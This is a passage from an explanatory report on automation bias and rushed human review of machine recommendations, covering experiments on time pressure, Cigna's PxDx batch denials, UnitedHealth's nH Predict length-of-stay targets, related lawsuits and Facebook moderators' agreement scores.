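| Correct recommendation, overridden (under-reliance) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendation, confirmed (over-reliance) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendation, overridden | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement with the software | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 68 |

Both reviewers agree with the software 80% of the time, but the first confirms 20% of its wrong recommendations and the second confirms 80% of them. The second reviewer could have gotten the same results without opening a file, by overriding every fifth recommendation.

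Over-reliance differs from default approval. A reviewer can study a case closely and still find a wrong recommendation convincing. She can also approve a correct recommendation without reading it, which counts as a success under these measures.

### When pressure helps and when it hurts

Research on this question began with simple detection tasks. According to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people complied more with a diagnostic aid under time pressure. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, also from 2009, Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure depended more on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

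Later experiments with reliable aids had less encouraging results. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure didn't improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to casework. People recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens, and each alien came with written rules linking symptoms to treatments. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its accuracy was 70%, counting each inferior medicine as half correct.

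In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien patient and turned red when the time ran out. They could take longer, but would then treat fewer patients.

| | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Over-reliance, no timer → timer | Seconds per case, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | | 86 → 44 |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 |
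| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 |

When the advice came first, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points. Swaroop and colleagues counted copying any recommendation that wasn't the best one as over-reliance, so part of the rise involves medicines that were inferior rather than wrong. Forty in every 100 recommendations were flawed, so people copied about seven more flawed answers per 100 cases with the timer.

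Average accuracy fell by only three points, since some of the copied answers earned half credit and some people would presumably have got those cases wrong anyway. A manager who tracked only accuracy and speed would see the time per case almost halve and accuracy drop slightly, but would not notice that reviewers were catching fewer of the machine's mistakes.

The timer made people less critical of the AI's advice, but it also made the advice more useful, because it lowered accuracy more among people working alone than among those with advice. Advice shown first raised accuracy by 23 points with the timer, from 51% to 74%, and by 11 points without it. The AI alone scored about 70%.

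An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found no significant rise in over-reliance. The researchers switched the timer on and off for each person, and people who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. This may explain the null result, though the researchers came up with that explanation only after seeing the data. They then designed the second experiment, in which each person worked either with a timer throughout or without one.

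### Face matching and generative AI

A more recent experiment found that people relied more on the machine when hurried, but did not find that they accepted significantly more of its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether the photos showed the same person, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and then answered again. They knew the system was right in 92.3% of cases.

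The advice raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%. The gain was slightly larger at two seconds than at ten, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the system was wrong, its advice cut people's accuracy by 44% at two seconds and by 31% at ten, relative to their first answers. Hua and colleagues had predicted a larger drop at two seconds, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each person saw only two system errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces also produced no significant effects.

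At every time limit, people with advice scored between 78% and 80%, while the system alone scored 92.3%. They missed many of its errors and overruled some of its correct decisions. Someone who approved every answer without looking would have scored higher than the average participant. If an organisation cares only about average accuracy, a result like this is an argument for removing the reviewer. The case for keeping her depends on her correcting the 7.7% of decisions that the system gets wrong, which she can do only if she examines each one.

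Time pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested advice from generative AI using two measures. RAIR is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice, and RSR is how often people whose first answer was right resist wrong advice. Time pressure lowered both measures, as well as accuracy. If people had simply deferred to the AI more, RAIR should have risen, because they would have taken more of its good advice too.

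The same experiment put some participants at risk of losing money for mistakes. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their use of the advice also got worse overall.

Some studies measure only how far people move towards the advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured reliance in 560 pathology estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These averages don't show whether the extra reliance was on good or bad advice.

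*Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as established that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. It proposes a new measure of reliance and tests whether people with less time score higher on it. In the test, 20 people had one hour to build a web application and 20 had four, all using any AI tools they liked. Because the test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, it isn't independent evidence that it does. The earlier experiments support that assumption fairly well, but they are less consistent about whether hurried people accept more of the machine's errors, which matters more for human review.

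### Why less time favours the displayed answer

Psychologists often model quick decisions as *evidence accumulation*. A person gathers evidence bit by bit and keeps a mental running total, which moves towards one answer or the other. If time runs out, she chooses whichever side the total is on. A recommendation on the screen gives its own side a head start:

total after *t* seconds = lean towards the recommendation + (evidence per second × *t*) + noise

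The evidence tends to point towards the truth, so it counters the lean when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the lean equals 2 units, each second of inspection adds 0.2 units of evidence, and after *t* seconds the noise has a standard deviation of √*t*. These invented numbers give the following results.

| Seconds of inspection | Correct recommendations confirmed | Wrong recommendations confirmed | Wrong recommendations confirmed by someone with no lean |
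|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 91% | 33% | 19% |
| 60 | 96% | 10% | 6% |

After five seconds the reviewer has gathered about one unit of evidence, half of what she needs to cancel her lean toward approval. After 60 seconds she has gathered 12. Cutting the time from 20 seconds to five doubles her over-reliance but doesn't change how she handles correct recommendations. Default approval is the extreme case, in which she inspects nothing and approves because of the lean alone.

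Leaning on the machine's advice can still help. With five seconds to decide, she would be right in 67% of cases without leaning on it. If she leans on it, she would be right in 85% of cases when the machine is right nine times in ten, but in 62% when it is right half the time. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern with reliable and unreliable aids.

Another luggage experiment supports the assumption that hurried people gather less evidence. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices uncover each hidden X-ray piece by piece with a mouse. People with five seconds uncovered less of the harmless bags than people with ten, and their accuracy was 84% instead of 90%. Most of the difference seemed to come from missed weapons. People working without an automated aid were right 88% of the time. With the aid, which was right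 85% of the time, their accuracy fell to 86%.

Hua and colleagues' results fit the other assumption, that people defer to advice in more cases when they have little evidence of their own. Participants who called their first answer a guess changed it to match the system in about 30% of cases when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who felt certain changed their answer in about 7% of cases either way.

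### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Swaroop and colleagues explain over-reliance as *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. People short of time stop adjusting sooner. If this is right, asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice should reduce the effect of time pressure, and in their experiment it partly did. The timer raised over-reliance by 8 points when people answered first, compared with 18 when the advice came first. Rieger and Manzey likewise found that the aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice followed the person's own inspection.

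This protection takes time. With the timer running, people who answered before seeing the advice took 55 seconds per case, 14 seconds (about a third) longer than those who saw it at once. An office with a fixed quota would have to make up that time elsewhere.

Delaying the advice doesn't always help. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people compared faces without time pressure and either saw the advice immediately or had to ask for it. When advice was available only on request, they asked for it in about 27% of cases, and overall accuracy was no different. People who asked for advice tended to follow it, while those who didn't ask lost the benefit of advice that was usually correct.

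The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is hurried. Cao and colleagues (2023) studied advice that arrived after a person's first answer. Swaroop and colleagues report that, in this study, shortening the first look didn't consistently increase reliance on the advice, and shortening the time to reconsider usually reduced it. In terms of the accumulation model, the person starts closer to her own answer and needs time to move away from it. Hurried people seem to keep whichever answer is already in place, which is the software's answer in an office where the software fills in the decision before anyone opens the file.

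### Software developers with an output target

He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months at the software company that told its engineers to double their output. The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month before the target to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The share of pull requests that engineers merged into the product fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same.

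A steady merge rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review. Merging a change corresponds to confirming a recommendation, so the rate would also hold steady or rise if reviewers had stopped reading. The small fall is slight evidence against reviewers approving everything by default, but authors may have abandoned some of the unmerged changes.

Reversals are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge. But engineers reverse a change only if they notice a fault and choose to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers catch ten of them, and engineers later reverse one in five of the rest. If the reviewers stopped catching anything, reversals would rise from four per 1,000 changes to six, which is easy to miss in a company whose output is also growing.

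Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a fix soon after merging an AI-written change.

Some reviewers kept reading the changes they were sent. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Careful review also remained slow. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth once took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review rather than by speeding it up.

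Light review also occurs in open-source projects, where volunteers often work without an employer's quota. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The output target therefore can't fully explain the thinner review at the company.

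### How the experiments differ from a job with a quota

The participants in Swaroop's experiments earned $7 for a session of about 37 minutes, and the best performer in each group received another $3. They had no manager and risked at most a small bonus by working slowly. An employee who could be dismissed over her productivity score has a much stronger reason to hurry. But her training, professional duties and concern for real applicants may also give her reasons to slow down.

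Overriding was also as easy as confirming, because participants only had to click a different answer, without writing reasons or finding a supervisor. The experiments therefore test time pressure without the work of justifying an override in a real office. In the patent studies, examiners faced time limits and paperwork but had no machine recommendation to confirm. Neither kind of study shows how large the effect of time pressure is when a reviewer has a machine recommendation and must also do paperwork to override it.

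The sessions were also too short to show the effects of months of repetition. Patent examiners recovered some of their accuracy within a year of having their time cut, so practice may help reviewers as well. But after only five minutes with a timer, Swaroop's participants kept working fast when it was removed. If employees form the same habit, they may not use extra time given to them later.

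## Insurance claims: batch denials and algorithmic length-of-stay targets

Cigna's doctors could reject 50 claims at once, whereas participants in the experiments answered one case at a time, even when they had only two seconds. The doctors used a program that Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

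Cigna's PxDx system handles bills for care that patients have already received. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it accepts each one as medically necessary. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on each bill against this list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software marks the claim for denial and passes it to one of Cigna's medical directors. Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

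According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. The table compares the time this took with the time the same claims would take at four minutes each.

| | At 1.2 seconds each | At four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 claims | 100 hours | 20,000 hours |
| One doctor's 121,000 claims | 40 hours | about 8,070 hours |

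Four minutes is a rough benchmark, taken from the handle time on Cigna's productivity dashboard for a prior authorization, which is a different task. A small bill might need less time. If each doctor has 160 hours a month for casework, 20,000 hours of individual review would occupy about 63 doctors for the whole two months, compared with the more than 70 doctors to whom Cigna sent the dashboard.

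The number of denials comes from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the column counted denials, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about it.

The company tracked these cases on a monthly scorecard, but a production target can hardly explain the speed of the reviews, because a doctor who has no records to read can only sign, whether or not the company counts cases. With PxDx, the employer therefore built default approval into the process, whereas in most other workplaces it develops because reviewers run out of time.

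### From unread payments to unread denials

Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims without reading them. Former executives said processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, because staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. Many of the tests being claimed cost about as much, so it was cheaper to pay. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who had helped build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, led the Cigna team that changed this practice.

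In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. At the time, it was paying every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that with PxDx the company would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each denial had cost $200 to process in the usual way, the company would have lost money, but a batch signature costs almost nothing, so the denials became worthwhile. Officials acknowledged in their presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", and Cigna added the test to the list.

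Doctors' time was probably not the main expense. At an assumed $200 an hour, four minutes of a doctor's time would have cost about $13, leaving most of the $135. But the doctor would have had little to read in those four minutes unless someone had first collected the patient's records, and former Cigna doctors said the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information about the patient.

Before the change, Cigna paid claims for the nerve test without anyone reading the files. Nobody read them afterwards either, according to the former employees, but Cigna now denied a claim if the codes didn't match. This may have been an improvement where Cigna had been paying for useless tests, but it also shifted the work of correcting mistakes from the company to patients and their doctors.

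In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would produce 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without anyone examining the case.

An appeal could also take a long time. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor seems to have applied much the same rule as the software, which suggests that a real review wouldn't have fixed every error.

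### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the original reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain why.

The company answered at greater length that July. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described software that matched codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings, and denied that it was artificial intelligence or an algorithm. It said that most patients paid nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for the service. On a web page listing eight facts about the process, Cigna added that:

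- it automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through PxDx, and the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims
- a doctor's office could correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, or appeal
- medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match, and had no incentive to deny them
- Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, used a similar process
- the savings went to employers and other clients, not to Cigna's profits.

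These percentages are compatible with the reporters' figures. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims PxDx processed, it processed about five million claims in those two months and approved 4.7 million. PxDx could speed up many payments and still produce hundreds of thousands of unread denials. But it could hardly have sped up payment for the nerve test, because Cigna had already been paying those claims without review.

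PxDx denies no care in the sense that the patient has already had the test, but van Terheyden still received a bill. Calling code matching an algorithm, or declining to, doesn't change whether the doctor examined the case.

Cigna's best argument is that a doctor may have nothing more to examine. If a plan covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses, and the bill lists none of them, a doctor reviewing the claim is likely to deny it too. The doctor would find an error only if the office that ordered the test had failed to list a covered diagnosis, or if the rule was wrong for that patient. Cigna offers resubmission for the first problem, but the second requires someone to consider the patient individually. Muney told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims, which is hard to reconcile with Cigna's statement that its medical directors did. ProPublica also disputes the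 comparison with Medicare, whose automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

Some of Allegheny's call screeners felt pressure to agree with the software, although they knew of no official limit on overrides. UnitedHealth Group reportedly set an explicit agreement target for rehabilitation stays under Medicare Advantage, a form of Medicare that private insurers run.

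The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, projects how many days of care a patient will need by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about six million patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for the health news organisation STAT. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), they found that naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the projected days, and later within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% figure as an overall target and reports that employees faced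 dismissal if they didn't follow the projections closely.

The same target can be hard for one employee to meet even when a whole company would meet it easily. Suppose nH Predict projects an average stay of 20 days and is exactly right on average, but patients' real needs vary around the projection with a standard deviation of eight days. Across 100,000 patients, the long and short stays cancel out, so the average will almost certainly fall within 1% of the projection (less than five hours) even if everyone stays as long as they need. With only 50 patients, the stays cancel out less reliably, so a case manager who lets each patient stay as long as necessary has about a 14% chance of ending within 1% of the projection and about a 40% chance of ending within 3%.

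To meet the target reliably, she would have to adjust some patients' stays to fit the projection. In principle she could lengthen or shorten them, but an insurer has little reason to object when patients go home early. These numbers are invented, and it is unclear from the available accounts exactly how naviHealth calculated each employee's result.

Several sources repeat the 1% target, but they don't independently confirm it. WBUR interviewed Ross about his own findings in *UnitedHealth pushed staff to follow an insurance payment algorithm. Patient care suffered* (2023). The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents but also credits STAT with exposing the algorithm. The evidence therefore comes from one investigation, which relied on documents and on interviews with employees.

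A spokesman for UnitedHealth's Optum division told *Medical Economics* that the company doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, only as a guide to inform families and caregivers about the help a patient may need (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). The quoted statement doesn't mention a target. Managers can penalise people who depart from a tool's advice even when the tool is officially advisory.

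UnitedHealth's records could show whether the target changed decisions. If it did, then soon after naviHealth tightened the target from 3% to 1%, more stays should have ended on or near the projected day. More accurate software could have the same effect, so the comparison would have to cover a period in which nH Predict didn't change.

### The "90% error rate"

The most widely quoted figure about the nH Predict software is a 90% error rate, alleged in a November 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth by the families of two patients who had died. The families based this figure on the share of appeals that patients won. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed.

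If both numbers are right, then out of 100,000 denials, patients appealed 200 and won 180. Nobody reconsidered the other 99,800, so the proportion of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate is a poor guide to uncontested denials. It also doesn't measure how accurately nH Predict forecasts a stay, which would require comparing the projected days with the days patients needed.

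The inspector general of the US health department sampled denials instead of relying on appeals. In 2022 it reported that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests in its 2019 sample from Medicare Advantage insurers met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered many insurers and kinds of care, so this isn't an error rate for nH Predict either, but the inspector general listed rehabilitation and nursing facilities among the places where wrongful denials were most likely.

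HEALTH CARE un-covered reports more recent federal findings that insurers overturned about 95% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. This is good evidence that the appealed denials were poor decisions, or at least that the first reviewer had too little information. In a 2026 press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, the two senators refer to almost all initial denials being overturned, without limiting this to denials that were appealed.

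Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old whose estate leads the lawsuit, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility that July. According to the complaint, his family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. He is therefore not among the 90% whose appeals succeeded. Whether his denial was wrong depends on his medical records, not on how often other people won their appeals.

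### What the Senate investigators found

For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The staff found that all three denied post-acute care, meaning care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after a hospital stay, far more often than other care.

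| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All requests | 7.3% | 7.6% |

In 2022, naviHealth managed post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare for a full year for the first time. The timing is suggestive, but these figures can't show the effect of the 1% target because they count refused admissions, while the target concerned how long admitted patients stayed.

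In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those staff had to review. Minutes of an internal committee recorded "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning a higher denial rate. The minutes attributed the increase to evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The subcommittee adds that clinicians still made the denials. The internal committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

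UnitedHealthcare's explanation is plausible, because software that finds the relevant page of a long file can make a reviewer faster and more accurate. Another possible explanation is that hurried reviewers accepted whatever reason for refusal the software showed them. To test these explanations, other clinicians could read the full files of the additional denials without seeing the software's output or the first decision. The increase is described as "validated" in the minutes, but the subcommittee doesn't explain how UnitedHealthcare checked it.

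The committee heard about a second tool, which pointed reviewers to evidence in a patient's file and cut six to ten minutes from each review. When members asked whether this could bias decisions, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for verifying the evidence. Reviewers can do that only if their employer lets them spend some of the saved time on it.

A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a hospital patient. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. At CVS, reviewers could see what the company's software recommended, although CVS said it didn't direct them to read or rely on those notes. If the experiments on advice are a guide, simply displaying the recommendation could have influenced the reviewers.

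Software may not explain every increase in denials. Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to evaluate such requests. The subcommittee couldn't establish how far Humana used automation to deny care. Humana had also rewritten its standard letters, partly to help it "uphold a denial on appeal". Prepared letters make refusing less work, as did the text that nurses drafted for Cigna's doctors.

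Denials have remained common since then. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the three insurers in 2026 after new reports from the inspector general. Humana had denied 13.5% of nursing-facility requests by June 2024, compared with 6.3% in 2022. It also denied 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. The senators asked how many people evaluated these requests and what Humana was doing to stop software from unduly influencing them.

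### What "AI does not deny care" leaves open

UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna all maintain that AI doesn't deny care. Both PxDx and nH Predict are consistent with that claim. Cigna says PxDx contains no AI, and a Cigna doctor signs every denial. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide and that only a physician can refuse care as medically unnecessary. But the claim is only about who makes the final decision, not whether that person opened the file or could disagree without risking their job.

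Software also affects what a reviewer expects to find. Stacie Sutter, the billing executive who criticised the insurers' statements, told TechTarget that clinicians now see requests flagged by software rather than a random sample. Suppose ten of every 100 requests deserve refusal, and the software correctly approves 80 of the others. The reviewer gets the remaining 20, half of which deserve refusal. A clinician who used to refuse one request in ten now has good reason to refuse one in two. If she is short of time, she may start to deny requests just because they reached her, and half of those denials would be wrong.

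### The lawsuits

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna told the court that the suits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*).

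The judge has since narrowed the case, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He rejected some claims as too late and agreed with Cigna that three patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients probably struggle to tell which process produced a denial, since the letter van Terheyden received carried a doctor's signature.

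Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were giving evidence jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Both sides proposed 11 January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna's response.

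The outcome of *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, in Minnesota, depends on what the insurer promised its customers. The plaintiffs argue in their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they paid premiums for a claims review that UnitedHealth replaced with nH Predict. In February 2025 the judge let the breach-of-contract claims continue but dismissed most of the others. A *Joint Status Report* (2025) lists arguments UnitedHealth has reserved: that federal Medicare law overrides the claims, that patients had to finish the official appeals process before suing, and that the plaintiffs sued the wrong party.

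In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether it had designed the software to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The company still denies nearly all the allegations. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that September, it admits it didn't cover the care Lokken received after the denial, but it doesn't admit that the denial was wrong.

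No court has yet ruled on whether either company's doctors properly reviewed these cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the Lokken plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. The California court scheduled the Cigna trial for 30 November 2027.

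## Content moderation: fast queues and scores for agreement

naviHealth reportedly judged its case managers by how closely they matched the software's projections. Contractors that review posts for Facebook have instead judged moderators by how often they match a human auditor, while also timing them. An *agreement score* is a quality measure that counts a decision as correct when it matches an auditor's or a system's answer.

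### From flag to audit

When someone insults a religious group on Facebook, a user may report the post or software may flag it as possible hate speech. Users and software together flagged more than three million items a day, according to the New York University report *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020). Of the content Facebook acted on in early 2020, software had flagged 88.8% of the hate speech before any user reported it, but only 15.6% of the bullying.

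Facebook then routes the post to a queue. At CPL, a contractor in Dublin, separate queues held content flagged for pornography, hate speech or violence, and a "high priority" queue held material that needed immediate attention. The moderator clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", the last of which covered the post with a warning. If she deleted a post, she also had to choose the right reason from a long menu. Auditors later checked a sample of her decisions.

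If software flagged the insult, the moderator confirms the flag by deleting the post as hate speech and overrides it by choosing "ignore". She may not need a label to know why the post was flagged, because it is in the hate speech queue. Unlike the benefits officer, though, she has slightly more to do if she confirms, since she must pick a rule from the menu to delete a post but not to ignore it. Time pressure could therefore make her more likely to override the software.

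### What the accuracy score measures

Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which moderated content for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona, for *The Trauma Floor*. Facebook had told its contractors to put "accuracy" above every other measure. Each week an auditor at Cognizant checked 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions, and Facebook staff checked some of the auditor's decisions. Removing a post for the wrong reason counted as an error. The accuracy target was 95%, and the site never met it for long.

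A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel said that accuracy "is only judged by agreement". If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he said, the decision would be scored as correct. In Dublin, Christopher Gray lost a point for deleting a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest. He thought the baby was dead, but the auditor wasn't convinced, and the picture went back up.

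Such small samples also make the score unreliable. Suppose auditors check 55 of a moderator's decisions a week and would agree with 98% of her decisions if they checked them all. Her score would still fall below 95% in about one week in ten by chance. If they would agree with exactly 95%, it would fall below 95% in about half of all weeks. Moderators whose scores dropped below 95 risked their jobs, so they had good reason to dispute every error. Clifford Jeudy, who worked at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, told Barrett that he got about two thirds of his errors overturned. Cognizant then made appeals harder in Phoenix by requiring moderators to get a policy specialist's approval before the auditor would consider an appeal.

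Even so, an agreement score is at least an attempt to measure quality, which Debby Day couldn't get from Cigna. It should counteract the pressure to work fast on posts where the rule is clear, because the surest way to match a careful auditor is to read the post. The problem is with posts where a moderator can't tell what the rule requires.

### Why an unsure moderator guesses the auditor's answer

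An unsure moderator gets no credit for a well-reasoned answer that the auditor rejects, so she does best by predicting the auditor's answer. Former moderators in Phoenix told Newton that a team leader had made up a rule allowing images of choking unless the fingers visibly pressed into the skin. A moderator who thought this rule misread Facebook's policy would still have scored better by following it if the auditors did.

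Suppose a moderator decides 300 posts a day (all numbers here are invented). The rule is clear for 270 of them, and on those she matches the auditor 99% of the time. The other 30 are ambiguous. Auditors would leave up 40% of such posts, remove 36% as hate speech and remove 24% as bullying, but she can't tell which is which in the ten seconds she has. Her employer then starts showing her the software's suggested answer, which matches the auditor's on 70% of ambiguous posts.

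| What she does with the ambiguous posts | Matches per 100 | Her overall score | Time a day on ambiguous posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes them all as hate speech | 36 | 92.7% | 5 minutes |
| Leaves them all up | 40 | 93.1% | 5 minutes |
| Copies the software's answer | 70 | 96.1% | 5 minutes |
| Reads each one for three minutes | 80 | 97.1% | 90 minutes |

Without the software's answer, the moderator's best quick guess is to leave every post up, even though the auditors would remove 60 of every 100. A removal has to match the auditors' decision on both the action and the reason, so leaving a post up is safer when she is unsure of the reason.

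Once the moderator can see the software's answer, copying it lifts her score above the 95% target without taking extra time. Reading carefully would add one more point, which she doesn't need, and take an extra 85 minutes a day. Her employer times her on every post but audits only about one in 27, so the extra minutes would count against her even if nobody noticed the improvement.

The incentive to copy the automated suggestion grows if the auditor sees it too. An auditor who accepts the suggestion whenever he is unsure will agree more often with moderators who copy it, and the site's accuracy score will rise even though no decisions have improved. If the auditor accepts a wrong suggestion, a moderator who read carefully and overrode it will lose a point.

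This argument depends on auditors agreeing with the software often enough that its decisions are a good guide to theirs. If auditors overruled it on most ambiguous posts, a moderator who copied it would lose points.

### How long moderators had

The table gives the pace and the agreement targets that journalists and researchers have reported from Facebook's operation.

| Published | Site | Time or volume | Target for matching auditors |
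|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Not specified | Often ten seconds a decision | |
| 2019 | Cognizant, Phoenix | Under 30 seconds a post, up to 400 posts a day | 95% |
| 2019 | Cognizant, Tampa | | 98% |
| 2020 | CPL, Dublin | 30 to 60 seconds a post, 600 to 800 posts a shift | 98% |
| 2022 | Sama, Nairobi | 50 seconds a post | 84% |

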